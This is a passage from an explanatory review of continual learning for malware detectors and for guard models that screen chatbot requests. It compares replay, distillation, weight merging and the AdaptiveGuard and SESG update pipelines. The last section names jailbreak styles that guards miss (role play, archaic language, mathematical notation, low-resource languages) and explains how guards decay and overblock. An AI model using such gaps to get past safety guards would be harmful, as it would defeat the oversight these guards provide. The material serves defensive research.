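proportional share of family f = budget × (files in f ÷ all malware files)

equal share of family f = budget ÷ number of families

It then fills half of each family's share with typical files and half with outliers. It finds the outliers with an Isolation Forest, a set of decision trees that split the files at random values. Unusual files take fewer splits to separate from the rest than typical files do. A family with fewer files than its share contributes all of them.

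The tests covered detection on Windows files from 2018, with twelve monthly updates, and on Android apps from 2008 to 2016, with yearly updates. The table gives mean accuracy, with the proportional shares for the family-based method.

| Old samples replayed per update | Windows, random | Windows, family-based | Android, random | Android, family-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 93.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
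| 1,000 | 93.6% | 93.7% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| 10,000 | 94.1% | 94.7% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.4% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| 200,000 | 95.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| All (joint training) | 96.4% | 96.4% | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The family-based method never leads by more than 0.6 points, and the two are practically tied at 50,000 samples or more. On Android, 50,000 random samples come within 0.4 points of joint training, which used as many as 680,000. On Windows, based on the monthly file counts, replaying 50,000 old files per update would process about 70% less data over the year than joint training.

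Only about a tenth of the Android apps are malware, so that 0.4-point gap in accuracy could come from a drop of almost 4 points in recall. *MADAR* reports that F1, precision and recall led to the same conclusions, but gives no figures for them.

For family classification, it helps to choose carefully which old samples to keep. In the next table, the family-based method uses equal shares. Both tests again grew from 50 families to 100.

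| Old samples replayed per update | Windows: random | Windows: iCaRL | Windows: family-based | Android: random | Android: iCaRL | Android: family-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.9% | 53.9% | 66.4% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 57.3% |
| 5,000 | 82.0% | 63.9% | 83.8% | 83.0% | 77.2% | 86.8% |
| 20,000 | 84.6% | 66.8% | 85.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 91.5% |

Fine-tuning on new data alone reached about 26% accuracy on both collections, while joint training reached 86.5% on Windows and 94.2% on Android. Adding one or two carefully chosen old files per family raised accuracy on Windows by 40 points. So few files cannot teach the network much about a family, so they probably help mainly by keeping the network's scores for old families from sinking. With 20,000 samples, random selection was only 1.2 points behind the family-based method on Windows and 2.4 points behind on Android.

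Dividing the slots for old samples equally among malware families worked better than dividing them proportionally for identifying a sample's family, but worse for detecting malware. The Windows data contains 2,899 malware families, so an equal split of 10,000 slots gives each about three, and most slots go to tiny families that hardly affect detection. A proportional split gives 500 slots to a family that makes up 5% of the malware.

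*MADAR* also tested two older replay methods, experience replay and A-GEM, which uses stored examples to correct the direction of each weight update. Both did far worse than random replay. On the Android detection data they scored between 40% and 57%, although a program that never raised an alarm would have scored 89%. Results that bad suggest an unsuitable set-up more than a weakness of replay, so the comparison with random replay is the informative one.

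Research on images also finds that the choice of which examples to keep matters most when memory is tight. Yanowsky and Weinshall (2026), in *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers*, chose images using two numerical descriptions of each, and the gains were largest with the smallest buffers. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026) reports that methods which choose a fixed number of examples per class generally beat reservoir sampling but often need up to 100 per class. Their memory grows with the number of classes, so the 6,787 families that Joyce and colleagues counted would require up to about 680,000 files.

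*CARES* (2026) keeps the total fixed instead. At each update it pools the stored examples with the new ones, splits the capacity about equally among the classes, and reselects within each class. It compares examples using a separate network that never changes, so the choice doesn't shift as the classifier learns. *Uniform Herding* (2026) reselects examples with iCaRL's rule, using the current network. In its tests, changing the number of stored examples in active use affected the results more than changing the number retrieved.

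### Comparisons at equal compute

Selecting which examples to train on takes computing time. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) compares methods with that time included. Every method could keep all the old data, but the amount of computing per update was fixed.

In the main tests, an image network already trained on 1,000 classes was given another 1,000 over 20 updates. Each update allowed 400 training batches of 1,500 images, or 600,000 images in total, which was between a quarter and a half of all the images stored by then. A method that used the network to rate candidate images got only half as many batches. It rated three candidates for every image it trained on, and rating an image takes about a third as much computation as training on it because the weights aren't adjusted, so selection used as much computation as training.

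Under these rules, sampling at random from all stored images, old and new, matched or beat every alternative. The best of the compute-heavy selection methods, which groups similar images and samples from each group, did significantly worse than random sampling. Sampling equally from every class helped a little, by 2.5 points on average in one test. Training only on the newest images made the network forget the original classes completely.

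Distillation, which trains the new version to reproduce the old version's outputs, also did worse than plain replay. The gap was about one point in two tests (54.9% against 55.9%, and 64.0% against 64.9%) and nine points in a third, on landmark photographs in order of upload (26.4% against 35.7%). The comparison slightly disadvantaged distillation. If running the old model adds a third to the computation per batch, distillation should get three quarters as many batches as replay, but Prabhu and colleagues gave it two thirds. That might matter for the one-point gaps, but hardly for the nine-point one. More computation narrowed the landmark gap from 11.4 points with 40 batches per update to 3.9 with 400.

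No malware study in this line of work has repeated the test. *MADAR* compares methods by the number of samples they replay, which leaves out the computation needed to build the Isolation Forests. That computation may be small, since the trees can use the stored features and don't need the network. But for detection, random selection came within 0.6 points of selection with Isolation Forests at every budget, so even a little extra computation is hard to justify.

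Researchers have since tried adjusting the amount of replay during training. *Replay on Demand* (2026), written for language models that continue their general training on new text, fixes the size of each batch but lets the mix of old and new examples vary. The method selects examples by estimating how much of the model's error on each one further training could remove, so the share of old data can rise when the model starts to forget. Scoring the candidates takes extra computing, and that kind of overhead is why the compute-heavy methods did poorly in Prabhu and colleagues' tests.

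### Storage, labels and permission

Storing data for replay is often cheap. Prabhu and colleagues put the price at 2 cents per gigabyte per month on Google's cloud. One image collection they use as an example costs at most 6 cents a month to store and about $100 to train on once. At that price per gigabyte, the worked example's archive would cost $78 a month to store at first, and its features alone would cost at most 42 cents.

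The published procedure in *MADAR* adds every month's data to a permanent pool and chooses the replay samples from that pool. Its budgets of 1,000 or 50,000 samples therefore limit how much the detector trains on, not how much the operator stores. An operator who can store only 50,000 files in total would have to choose which to keep before knowing which malware families will matter later.

Old labels have to be right, because a harmless program stored in the buffer as "malware" reinforces the same error at every update that draws it. Antivirus verdicts on new files can still change, so Amalapuram and colleagues let samples into the buffer only after a fixed delay, and tested this with between 10% and 80% of labels wrong. They report that the delay reduced the spread of errors and made learning more stable. During the delay, however, nothing keeps the model from forgetting recent threats.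 With monthly updates and a three-month delay, files from January would be absent from training in February and March, unless the operator replayed them with their provisional labels.

Finally, the operator must be allowed to keep the data. Malware samples rarely belong to anyone who would object, but harmless files from customers' computers can contain personal information, and so can the chatbot requests that a guard model screens. Prabhu and colleagues reject the common argument that privacy law is the reason to study small buffers, because a rule that requires deletion also covers the examples in a small buffer, and a learning algorithm should not determine which examples are exempt.

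Emptying the buffer may not be enough either, because neural networks retain information about their training examples. Prabhu and colleagues cite work that reconstructed many of these examples from the trained network alone. An operator who has to remove someone's data from the detector as well as the archive cannot simply continue training from the old weights. The most direct solution is to train from scratch on the remaining data.

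## Can forgetting be limited when the old data is gone?

An operator who no longer has the old files cannot replay them or retrain on old and new files together. The deployed detector is then the only record of earlier threats, so the operator has to protect what the detector learned while training on new files alone. On malware, the older methods for doing this barely improved on unprotected fine-tuning. A newer method, RETROFIT, recovered about three quarters of the F1 lost on old Android apps in a test with four yearly updates.

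### When is the old data really gone?

He and colleagues argue that confidentiality and retention rules stop security companies from exchanging data, and that companies often delete old samples after use. Stein, Francia and colleagues (2026), in *Adapter-Based Few-Shot Continual Learning for Malicious Packet Recognition*, write that stored malware can leak or run by accident, and that privacy rules may require operators to discard data immediately after processing it. Ghiani and colleagues cite storage limits.

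These reasons do not apply to everyone. Storage is usually cheap compared with training, and an operator who keeps only the features has nothing that could run by accident. Rahman and colleagues accept that some malware detection companies can keep huge archives, and say that such companies do not need these methods. The constraint is more serious when the data is customers' harmless files or chatbot requests, when a company receives a trained detector without its training data, or when a detector updates itself on a phone. An operator who has to delete customers' files may still be able to keep the malware and replay it, which covers one of the two classes the detector needs.

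### Penalties on moving important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for the old data:

loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value before the update, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, estimated from the squared gradients on the old data, so an operator has to calculate Fᵢ before deleting that data. Synaptic intelligence (SI), a related method, estimates importance during the original training, from how much each weight's movement reduced the loss.

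The invented three-feature Android detector shows a weakness of EWC. Fine-tuning on new data alone lowered the score of old malware to 0, and raising the second weight from 3 to 6 would have prevented this. EWC cannot raise that weight, because its penalty only pulls weights back towards their old values. Once training lowers the score of the new messaging apps to −3, old malware still scores 0. A stronger penalty keeps the score of old malware higher only by stopping the detector from fully learning the new apps.

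The weakness comes from treating each weight separately. A table with an importance value for every pair of weights would show that lowering the first weight does no harm if the second rises by the same amount. Training with the penalty would then reach the weights (0, 6, 6), which classify everything correctly. But a detector with 20 million weights would need a table with 400 trillion entries, so EWC keeps only one number per weight.

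### Distillation from the previous version

Learning without forgetting (LwF), which Li and Hoiem published in 2017, needs only the old network. Before the update, the operator runs the old version on the new files and records its probabilities. The new version then learns from the labels and from those probabilities together:

loss = loss against the labels + λ · loss against the old version's probabilities

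In the invented detector, the old version gives the new malware a 0.05 probability of being malicious and the harmless messaging apps 0.50. If both parts of the loss are cross-entropy and λ is 1, the loss is lowest when the new output is halfway between the label and the old output, which is 0.52 for the new malware and 0.25 for the messaging apps. Old malware keeps a probability of 0.87, but the detector barely catches the new malware. Stopping plain fine-tuning early worked better, giving 0.88 for old malware and 0.73 for new.

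The trouble is that distillation also preserves the old version's mistakes. Ghiani and colleagues tried a version that gives more weight to files the old detector classified correctly:

weight of a file = α + β if the old verdict was right, α if it was wrong

They set α to 1 and β to 0.3, so samples the old detector misclassified still had a weight of 1, compared with 1.3 for those it classified correctly. Because they also used replay, their test doesn't show how well the weighting would work without old data.

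### Confining the update to a small part of the network

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the old weights and learns a small correction. For a layer with weight table W, the new table is

W_new = W + A × B

where A has one row per input and r columns, and B has r rows and one column per output. The number r is the rank. A layer with 20,000 inputs and 1,024 neurons has about 20.5 million weights. With a rank of 8, A and B together have about 168,000, or 0.8% as many. The correction reads only 8 combinations of the inputs, which limits how many ways it can change the layer's behaviour.

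A low-rank update does not guarantee that a detector keeps its old verdicts. The invented detector has a single output, so every change to its weights has rank 1, including the one that ruined its detection of old malware. Any protection has to come from the size of a real network, where a low-rank update changes the weights in only a few of the many possible directions.

### Eight methods on Windows malware in 2022

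In their 2022 study of Windows malware, Rahman and colleagues tested eight methods that store no old files: EWC, its variant online EWC, SI, LwF and four versions of generated replay. Generated replay trains a second network to produce artificial examples resembling the old data, then mixes them into the update. The table gives mean accuracy over the twelve monthly detection updates and as the number of malware families grows from 50 to 100. The last column is an easier family test, in which the network is given the group of five families that a file comes from.

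| Method | Monthly detection | Families | Families, group known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new data alone | 93.1% | 26.6% | 75.7% |
| EWC | 92.8% | 8.4% | 85.9% |
| Online EWC | 93.1% | 9.0% | 78.8% |
| SI | 93.0% | 27.3% | 73.6% |
| LwF | 93.2% | 11.9% | 93.9% |
| Generated replay, four versions | 93.1–93.4% | 26.6–27.0% | 77.7–86.9% |
| Joint training | 95.9% | 87.7% | 97.1% |

In monthly malware detection, the best of the eight methods would prevent about 3,000 errors per million files compared with no protection against forgetting, while joint training would prevent 28,000. Replaying a random 1% of the old files prevented about three times as many errors as the best method. In classifying malware families, EWC and LwF did much worse than no protection. LwF came close to joint training only when the network was given the group of families each file belonged to, and a deployed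 detector usually doesn't have that information.

Rahman and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they did not test separately. Researchers developed these methods largely on handwritten digits, where the classes are easy to separate, whereas Windows files of different classes overlap heavily and some families are far more common than others. The features also depend on one another, because a program's header, code and imported functions have to fit together. A generator that ignores this could produce feature values that no real program would have. The usual tests simulate drift by shuffling the pixels of each image in a fixed way, which a network can apparently learn more easily than real changes in software.

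LwF did better on Android apps in three-month batches, where Ghiani and colleagues found that it had one of the two highest average F1 scores on past and current data among five existing methods. After an update with LwF, the detector missed an average of 3.3% of the malware in the previous batch that it had caught before. With unprotected fine-tuning, that share reached 15.8% in the worst update.

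### RETROFIT: a small update, then a selective merge

RETROFIT, which He and colleagues published in November 2025, combines a low-rank update with a more selective form of distillation. Each update has four steps:

1. **Train a small correction.** Freeze the deployed weights W, fill A with random numbers and freeze it too, then train only B on the new files. The old model uses W, and the newly adapted model uses W + A × B.
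2. **Choose a teacher for each file.** If the old model gives the correct label a high enough probability, it becomes the teacher. Otherwise the adapted model does, if it is confident enough. If neither is, the file has no teacher.
3. **Learn a mask.** Give each entry of B a multiplier, collected in a table M. Train the multipliers so that the merged model matches the chosen teachers and the labels, with a penalty that pushes them towards zero. For malware, only the top 1% of entries start with a positive multiplier.
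4. **Merge.** Replace W with W + A × (M ⊙ B), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and discard the rest.

Choosing the teacher this way avoids the problem that LwF had in the invented detector. The old version gives the new malware a probability of only 0.05, so it is not used as the teacher for those files. The rule relies on correct labels. If an antivirus product wrongly labels a harmless app as malware, the old model's correct prediction counts as an error, and the adapted model may then be used as the teacher and pass on the wrong label. He and colleagues chose this strict rule for malware because they consider its labels reliable, but labels for the newest files are less so.

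RETROFIT was tested on the same Android apps used to measure how much a fine-tuned model forgets, with one update a year from 2015 to 2018. ResAdapt, one of the comparison methods, adds small trainable layers to the network. The table gives F1 scores.

| Method | Old apps, 2015 | Old apps, 2016 | Old apps, 2017 | Old apps, 2018 | New apps, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new data alone | 0.901 | 0.825 | 0.621 | 0.656 | 0.942 |
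| LwF | 0.920 | 0.840 | 0.735 | 0.656 | 0.919 |
| ResAdapt | 0.916 | 0.850 | 0.718 | 0.746 | 0.945 |
| RETROFIT | 0.935 | 0.926 | 0.882 | 0.877 | 0.940 |
| Joint training | 0.967 | 0.955 | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.938 |

By 2018, RETROFIT had closed 77% of the gap on old apps between plain fine-tuning and joint training, and it lost only 0.002 on new apps. Two other distillation methods scored 0.651 and 0.652 on old apps, no better than plain fine-tuning. The detector that He and colleagues never updated scored 0.759 on old apps, higher than any of these methods except RETROFIT.

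The break-even calculation used earlier to compare fine-tuning with joint training also applies to RETROFIT. RETROFIT beats plain fine-tuning if more than about 0.9% of the apps a detector scans resemble the old ones, and joint training beats RETROFIT above about 2.9%. These thresholds are rough because they depend on F1 differences of only 0.002 on new apps.

Both the low rank and the rule for choosing teachers seem to matter. When He and colleagues let the update change every weight, the retention score for earlier years fell by 10.6%. Replacing their merge with AdaMerging, an existing method that learns how much of each layer to take from each model, lowered it by 5.5%. Training a separate model for each year and combining them at the end worked badly on new malware, with an F1 of at most 0.876 on the 2018 apps.

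### What the forgetting bound assumes

He and colleagues also prove a limit on how far RETROFIT's probabilities can drift on old data:

average drift ≤ constant × [(κ + ρ) · ΣEₜ + √δ + ε]

Eₜ is the size of the correction merged in update t, and κ is the rank divided by the number of inputs, averaged over the layers. The other terms come from the assumptions that masks from different updates overlap by at most ρ on average, that the merged model stays within δ of its teacher wherever that teacher is confident, and that the random table A distorts distances by at most ε.

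An operator cannot check the assumption about δ on the old files, because they are gone. The training program compares the merged model with its teachers only on new files. If an old malware family resembles nothing in the new data, the merged model could drift on it unnoticed, as the invented detector did with its second feature.

The sum ΣEₜ also grows with every update, so the bound loosens over time. A vendor that releases weekly would merge 52 corrections a year, while the experiment had four. The constant has no stated value, so an operator can't use the formula to calculate how much F1 is at risk. A small change in probability can also still flip a borderline verdict.

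### What RETROFIT costs to run

He et al. argue that RETROFIT is much more efficient than ordinary fine-tuning, but they base this on its far smaller number of trained weights, not on measured running time. Training still runs each file through all the frozen weights, so computing time falls by much less than the number of trained weights does.

In the work of Prabhu and colleagues, running a network on an example took about a third as much computation as training on it. As a rough estimate, then, if running a network on a file takes 1 unit of computation, training on it takes 3. Per file and epoch, training B takes at most 3 units, learning the mask takes at most 3 more, and running the old and adapted models adds 2. The total is at most 8 units, compared with 3 for plain fine-tuning with the same number of epochs.

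RETROFIT could therefore take up to 2.7 times as much computing as plain fine-tuning. In the worked example, that would raise a year of weekly updates from 20.8 million passes to the equivalent of about 55 million, less than 1% of the computing needed to retrain from scratch every week. The amount of computing does not grow with the archive, and the merged network is no larger than the old one. Choosing the rank, the confidence thresholds and the strength of the penalties would take additional computing.

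### Averaging the old and new networks

FreeMOCA, which Asadi and colleagues published in May 2026, is simpler. It fine-tunes the detector on the new files without any protection, then mixes the result with the old network, layer by layer:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × old weights + λ × fine-tuned weights

In the invented detector, λ = 0.6 mixes the old weights (3, 3, 0) with the fine-tuned weights (−1, 3, 5) to give (0.6, 3, 3), and the bias becomes −2.4. The mixed detector assigns a probability of being malicious of 0.77 to the old malware, 0.65 to the new malware, 0.08 to the old harmless app and 0.14 to the new harmless app. It classifies all four correctly, though less confidently than before.

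Averaging the weights of two linear detectors averages their scores exactly, but this is not true of deep networks. FreeMOCA depends on the loss staying low along the straight line between the old and new weights. Starting training from the old weights makes this more likely, because each neuron tends to keep its role. One variant sets λ separately for each layer, with a smaller value for layers that changed more.

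Asadi and colleagues compared FreeMOCA with older methods on malware detection, with monthly updates for Windows and yearly updates for Android, and on family classification as the number of malware families grew from 50 to 100. MalCL is a form of generated replay designed for malware. All figures are mean accuracy, and the FreeMOCA ranges cover six variants.

| Method | Windows detection | Android detection | Windows families | Android families |
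|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new data alone | 92.1% | 96.0% | 22.9% | 26.5% |
| EWC | 90.9% | 95.4% | 25.6% | 17.1% |
| SI | 91.5% | 94.4% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| LwF | 93.0% | 95.2% | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| Generated replay | 91.8% | 95.5% | 26.6% | 22.9% |
| MalCL | 93.2% | 97.0% | 54.5% | 59.0% |
| FreeMOCA | 92.2–93.6% | 97.0% | 63.5–66.3% | 63.7–66.1% |
| Joint training | 96.5% | 97.8% | 88.5% | 86.1% |

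The older methods did as poorly as they had in 2022. On Windows detection, FreeMOCA's best variant closed about a third of the gap to joint training, while its worst gained only 0.1 points. The variants connect networks with either a straight line or a curve. Because FreeMOCA keeps only one earlier network, the curve passes through just two networks and is itself a straight line, so some of the difference between variants may be noise between training runs.

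The gain is much larger for families, where FreeMOCA closed about two thirds of the gap on Windows. But an operator with 5,000 stored files would probably do better by replaying them, since random replay of that many reached 82.0% on the same task, though with a different network.

An epoch of FreeMOCA took 49 seconds, compared with 3,804 for MalCL, and the operator has to keep only a 16-megabyte copy of the previous network. Asadi and colleagues warn that the averaging may work badly after large changes in the data, and that errors may build up over many updates. Their measurements give some support to the first warning. In monthly Windows detection, the rise in loss along the line between two successive networks was largest at the ninth update, so the problem does not simply fade as training goes on.

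### Freezing the network altogether

Stein and colleagues avoid further training after the first stage. Their classifier identifies the type of attack in a network packet, such as a port scan or a password-guessing attempt. They pretrained a transformer to fill in missing bytes in packets, adapted it with LoRA at rank 8 using 500 labelled packets for each of the first attack types, and then froze it. To add a new type, they run five example packets through the transformer and average the output vectors. The classifier assigns each packet to the type whose average is most similar to the packet's own vector.

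On one dataset, the classifier started with four attack types and added nine more in three rounds. Its accuracy fell from 99.9% to 61.1%, while two earlier methods ended at 52.3% and 41.9%. The network itself cannot forget, but packets of old types can still be misclassified as new ones, and accuracy on earlier types fell by 8.6 points on average.

The final test appears to contain 200 packets from each original type and 70 from each new one. If so, a classifier that recognised only the four original types would score 56%, which makes the 61.1% less impressive than it looks. Stein and colleagues also tried replay, storing five packets per type and continuing to train. This gave 59.5%, no better than leaving the network alone.

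### When the old attacks are missing but the files are not

A classifier can also forget how to resist an earlier form of attack even when the operator still has all the original files. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers facing adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an image that make a classifier give the wrong answer. They kept all the training images but, in one set of tests, fine-tuned the classifier only on the newest attack.

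The first attack limits the total change to an image's pixels. The next ones shift pixels around, change every pixel by a small amount, and alter the colours. Dai and colleagues reduced the resulting forgetting with a penalty on how far an attack can move the classifier's scores:

loss = loss on attacked images + λ × average of max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

h(x) is the list of scores for the original image, and the maximum is over all the changed images x′ that the attack allows. They proved an upper bound on the difference in loss between two attacks, which grows with how far each attack can move the scores. A classifier whose scores move little under the new attack should therefore lose less robustness to the old ones. The table gives accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images before and after each update.

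| Newest attack in training | Earlier attack in the test | Plain fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted pixels | Limited total change | 69.7% → 45.5% | 69.8% → 62.2% |
| Small change to every pixel | Shifted pixels | 54.5% → 11.2% | 61.5% → 47.3% |
| Altered colours | Shifted pixels | 11.2% → 3.9% | 47.3% → 25.8% |

The penalty slowed the forgetting but did not stop it. By the end, the classifier withstood all four attacks on 19.2% of images with the penalty and 2.5% without it. The updates took 36% to 53% longer with the penalty, and the first training took about twice as long.

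Including the earlier attacks in the updates helped much more. With the penalty added, the classifier withstood all four attacks on 34.9% of images, and each update took about three hours. Training from scratch on the strongest attack for each image reached 37.4% in 61 hours. Choosing an attack at random for each batch instead reached 30.8% in 13 hours. On two other image collections, training from scratch beat fine-tuning.

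## How are the classifiers that guard language models updated?

The operator of a guard model has to keep up with new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model past its safety rules. Retraining from the beginning takes much less time for a guard than for a malware detector that starts from random weights, because the guard starts from a pretrained base model that already handles ordinary text.

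Guards go out of date. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 and trained a guard with three billion parameters on the first month's data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Two recent systems update their guards in opposite ways. AdaptiveGuard makes very small updates to the deployed guard, each from a single prompt. SESG, which the Chinese security company Sangfor runs in production, discards the deployed weights in every round and retrains from the base model.

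### AdaptiveGuard: one prompt at a time

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built their guard from GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. They trained it for ten epochs on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts, which took 1.5 hours on one graphics processor. An extra term in the loss taught the network to tell ordinary prompts apart from 17,176 jailbreaks. After release, the guard updates itself in three steps:

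1. **Measure.** The guard turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and a program computes how far that list lies from the average safe training prompt and from the average unsafe one.
2. **Flag.** If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, which about 99% of training prompts stay under, the program flags the prompt as unfamiliar.
3. **Update.** The guard trains on that one prompt for one pass, using low-rank adaptation to learn a small correction.

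To test this, they used ten types of jailbreak with about 100 prompts each. They held out 50 prompts of each type for testing and fed the rest to the guard one by one. Detection of a new attack type reached its best level after 2 to 38 updates, with a median of two. Each update took 0.6 seconds, so training for the median attack took little more than a second. Llama Guard, Meta's much larger guard model, needed a median of four updates under the same procedure.

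Yang and colleagues also checked for forgetting on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 unsafe and 314 safe. Median F1 was 0.852 after low-rank updates and 0.800 after fine-tuning all the weights on the same prompts. They concluded that low-rank updates preserve earlier knowledge better.

### What a guard that blocks everything would score

All the prompts in these updates are unsafe, so false alarms can rise as they do when an operator fine-tunes a malware detector on malware alone. The extreme result would be a guard that blocks every request. On the 954 ordinary prompts, that guard would catch all 640 unsafe ones and wrongly block all 314 safe ones:

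F1 = 2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) = 0.803

The fully fine-tuned guard had an F1 of 0.800, slightly lower than a guard would score by blocking every prompt. Its F1 stayed between 0.800 and 0.801 after each of the ten attack types, and it caught every held-out jailbreak. These results suggest that it had learned to block nearly everything, because a working classifier's scores would probably vary more across ten different attacks. A guard that blocked all 314 safe prompts and missed four unsafe ones would score exactly 0.800.

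This check assumes the usual F1, with "unsafe" as the class to detect. But Yang and colleagues describe their F1 as accounting for both classes. If they averaged a separate F1 for each class, a guard that blocked everything would score only 0.40, and the comparison would not apply.

The low-rank result is better. F1 stayed within 0.4 points of its starting value throughout the updates, so the guard had not collapsed into blocking everything. But an F1 of 0.852 leaves the number of false alarms uncertain. A guard would get that score if it blocked no safe prompts and missed 165 unsafe ones, or if it missed no unsafe prompts and blocked 222 of the 314 safe ones. An operator would need the false positive rate to know which case is closer.

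The test for forgetting is also easier than it looks, because in the main experiments Yang and colleagues restarted the guard from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of its weights) before each attack type. The F1 of 0.852 is therefore for a guard that had learned one new attack from about 50 prompts, rather than ten in a row.

Yang and colleagues also ran all ten attacks in one continuous sequence. The guard detected 100% of each type when it trained on every available prompt, and 98% on average when training on each attack stopped once detection reached 95%. But they tested the guard on each attack after the update for that attack, which measures learning and would not reveal whether the guard still caught the first attack after the tenth. They nevertheless conclude that the guard retains what it learned about earlier attacks. They report no F1 on ordinary prompts for this run either, although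 by the end the guard could have trained on 492 unsafe prompts and no safe ones.

The test data contains no harmless prompts in the same style as the attacks. One of the ten attack types uses a language with little training data. A guard could detect 100% of those attacks by blocking everyone who writes in that language, and the published scores would not show this overblocking.

Yang and colleagues trained only on jailbreaks that the program for flagging unfamiliar prompts had flagged correctly. In deployment, an operator would have to label the flagged prompts before using them, or the guard would mostly learn to block harmless requests. On 1,050 jailbreaks and the 954 ordinary prompts, the program had a precision of 96.8% and a recall of 95.5%, which means it flagged about 33 ordinary prompts, or 3.5% of them. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, the program would flag about 955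 jailbreaks and 35,000 ordinary prompts in every million.

### SESG: back to the base model every round

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that has updated Sangfor's commercial guard since April 2026. The guard has 1.7 billion parameters and is based on Qwen3, an openly available language model. Sangfor released the original version on 30 March 2026, after training it on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English.

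The paper follows six updates. Three dealt with new styles of jailbreak (archaic language, role play and mathematical notation). The other three dealt with kinds of harmful content that the guard had not learned to recognise: false claims about territory, dangerous safety advice and help with gambling. Each update goes through the same steps:

1. **Confirm (about 2 hours).** Staff confirm that the guard is missing a new threat, describe it and collect at least 30 examples.
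2. **Generate (about 5 hours).** Larger language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless. The harmless ones share the style or topic of the harmful ones.
3. **Select (about 3 hours).** Programs check the labels, and the deployed guard then classifies each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the guard got wrong or was unsure about, plus a sample of the easy ones. Between 50% and 70% of the batch remains.
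4. **Train (about 6 hours).** Training starts from the Qwen3 base and adjusts all the weights for 1.5 epochs, on eight NVIDIA H100 chips.
5. **Test.** The system scores the new version and applies the release rule.

A round takes about 16 hours. Two of the six rounds needed a further training stage, which added about eight hours. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each new threat, labelling data by hand and retraining several times.

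The harmless examples in step 2 are the most important difference from AdaptiveGuard's updates. If the guard starts blocking requests just because they contain archaic language or gambling vocabulary, the harmless half of the batch corrects this during training.

### The release rule and the scores

The release rule uses F1 on a 0-to-100 scale, measured on test sets that Sangfor built mostly from customer traffic:

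- If the new version scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one, Sangfor releases it.
- If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new training data. After a second failure, staff take over.
- In all other cases, the system adds a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts and penalises missed threats more than false alarms. It then applies the same thresholds again.

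From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats this way. The exception was an attack in a low-resource language, because the models that write the training data are weak in such languages.

The table shows F1 on the six threats. The AdaptiveGuard scores come from Ming and colleagues' own test of that method.

| Threat, in order of update | Original guard | After its own round | Lowest in later rounds | After round six | AdaptiveGuard |
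|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archaic language | 72.7 | 96.7 | 95.2 | 96.2 | 93.6 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 18.8 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 86.4 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | – | 97.0 | 92.5 |

The guard lost no more than 0.9 points on any threat in any later round, so the rule's limit of 5 points was never reached. The limit is loose because it compares each version only with the one before it, so a guard could lose 4 points on the same threat in every round and still pass.

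F1 alone is not enough to judge a guard. On role play, the original guard had an F1 of 84.1 even though it wrongly blocked 66.9% of harmless requests, because it caught nearly all the harmful ones and the test set contains about twice as many harmful requests as harmless ones. A guard that blocked everything would have scored 79.7.

Although it was retrained on everything, the round-five version scored 1.5 to 2 points below its predecessor on all four earlier threats before the reinforcement-learning stage. That stage recovered most or all of each loss, but it lowered the score on mathematical notation, which the guard had not yet learned, from 73.2 to 68.7.

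Ming and colleagues also tracked six public tests of general safety screening. The largest dip was in round four, when F1 on OpenAI's moderation test fell from 77.8 to 73.8, before recovering to 77.0 in the next round. On S-Eval, a Chinese and English test, F1 fell from 93.7 to 91.1 over the first two rounds but ended at 94.7. After six rounds, the guard scored higher than the original on five of the six tests and 0.2 points lower on the other. The release rule covers only the new threats, so a larger dip on these tests would not have stopped a release.

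### Are the original 200,000 records in every round?

Ming and colleagues write that each round trains on the union of all the retained sets so far. Read literally, that means only the examples that survived step 3 in each round, without the original records. Other details suggest that the original records are included, though they never state this directly.

The six-hour training time suggests that the first round also used the original records. The retained set had at most about 2,800 examples, so 1.5 epochs would process at most about 4,200. Spread over six hours, that is one example every five seconds across eight powerful chips, which is far too slow for a model of this size. With the original records included, the rate is about 14 examples a second.

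The scores support the same conclusion. After the first round, the updated guard's F1 on the public tests was within 2 points of the original's, and the updated guard still failed on threats it had not yet learned. A base model trained only on a few thousand examples of one jailbreak style would probably have changed much more. The update is therefore very likely joint training from scratch, with about 1% more data in each round.

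The paper is also inconsistent about the starting weights. In one passage, training starts from the deployed guard, but in the detailed account of the training step and the discussion of the results, it starts from the base model. The base model is probably correct, since the detailed account includes a reason for choosing it.

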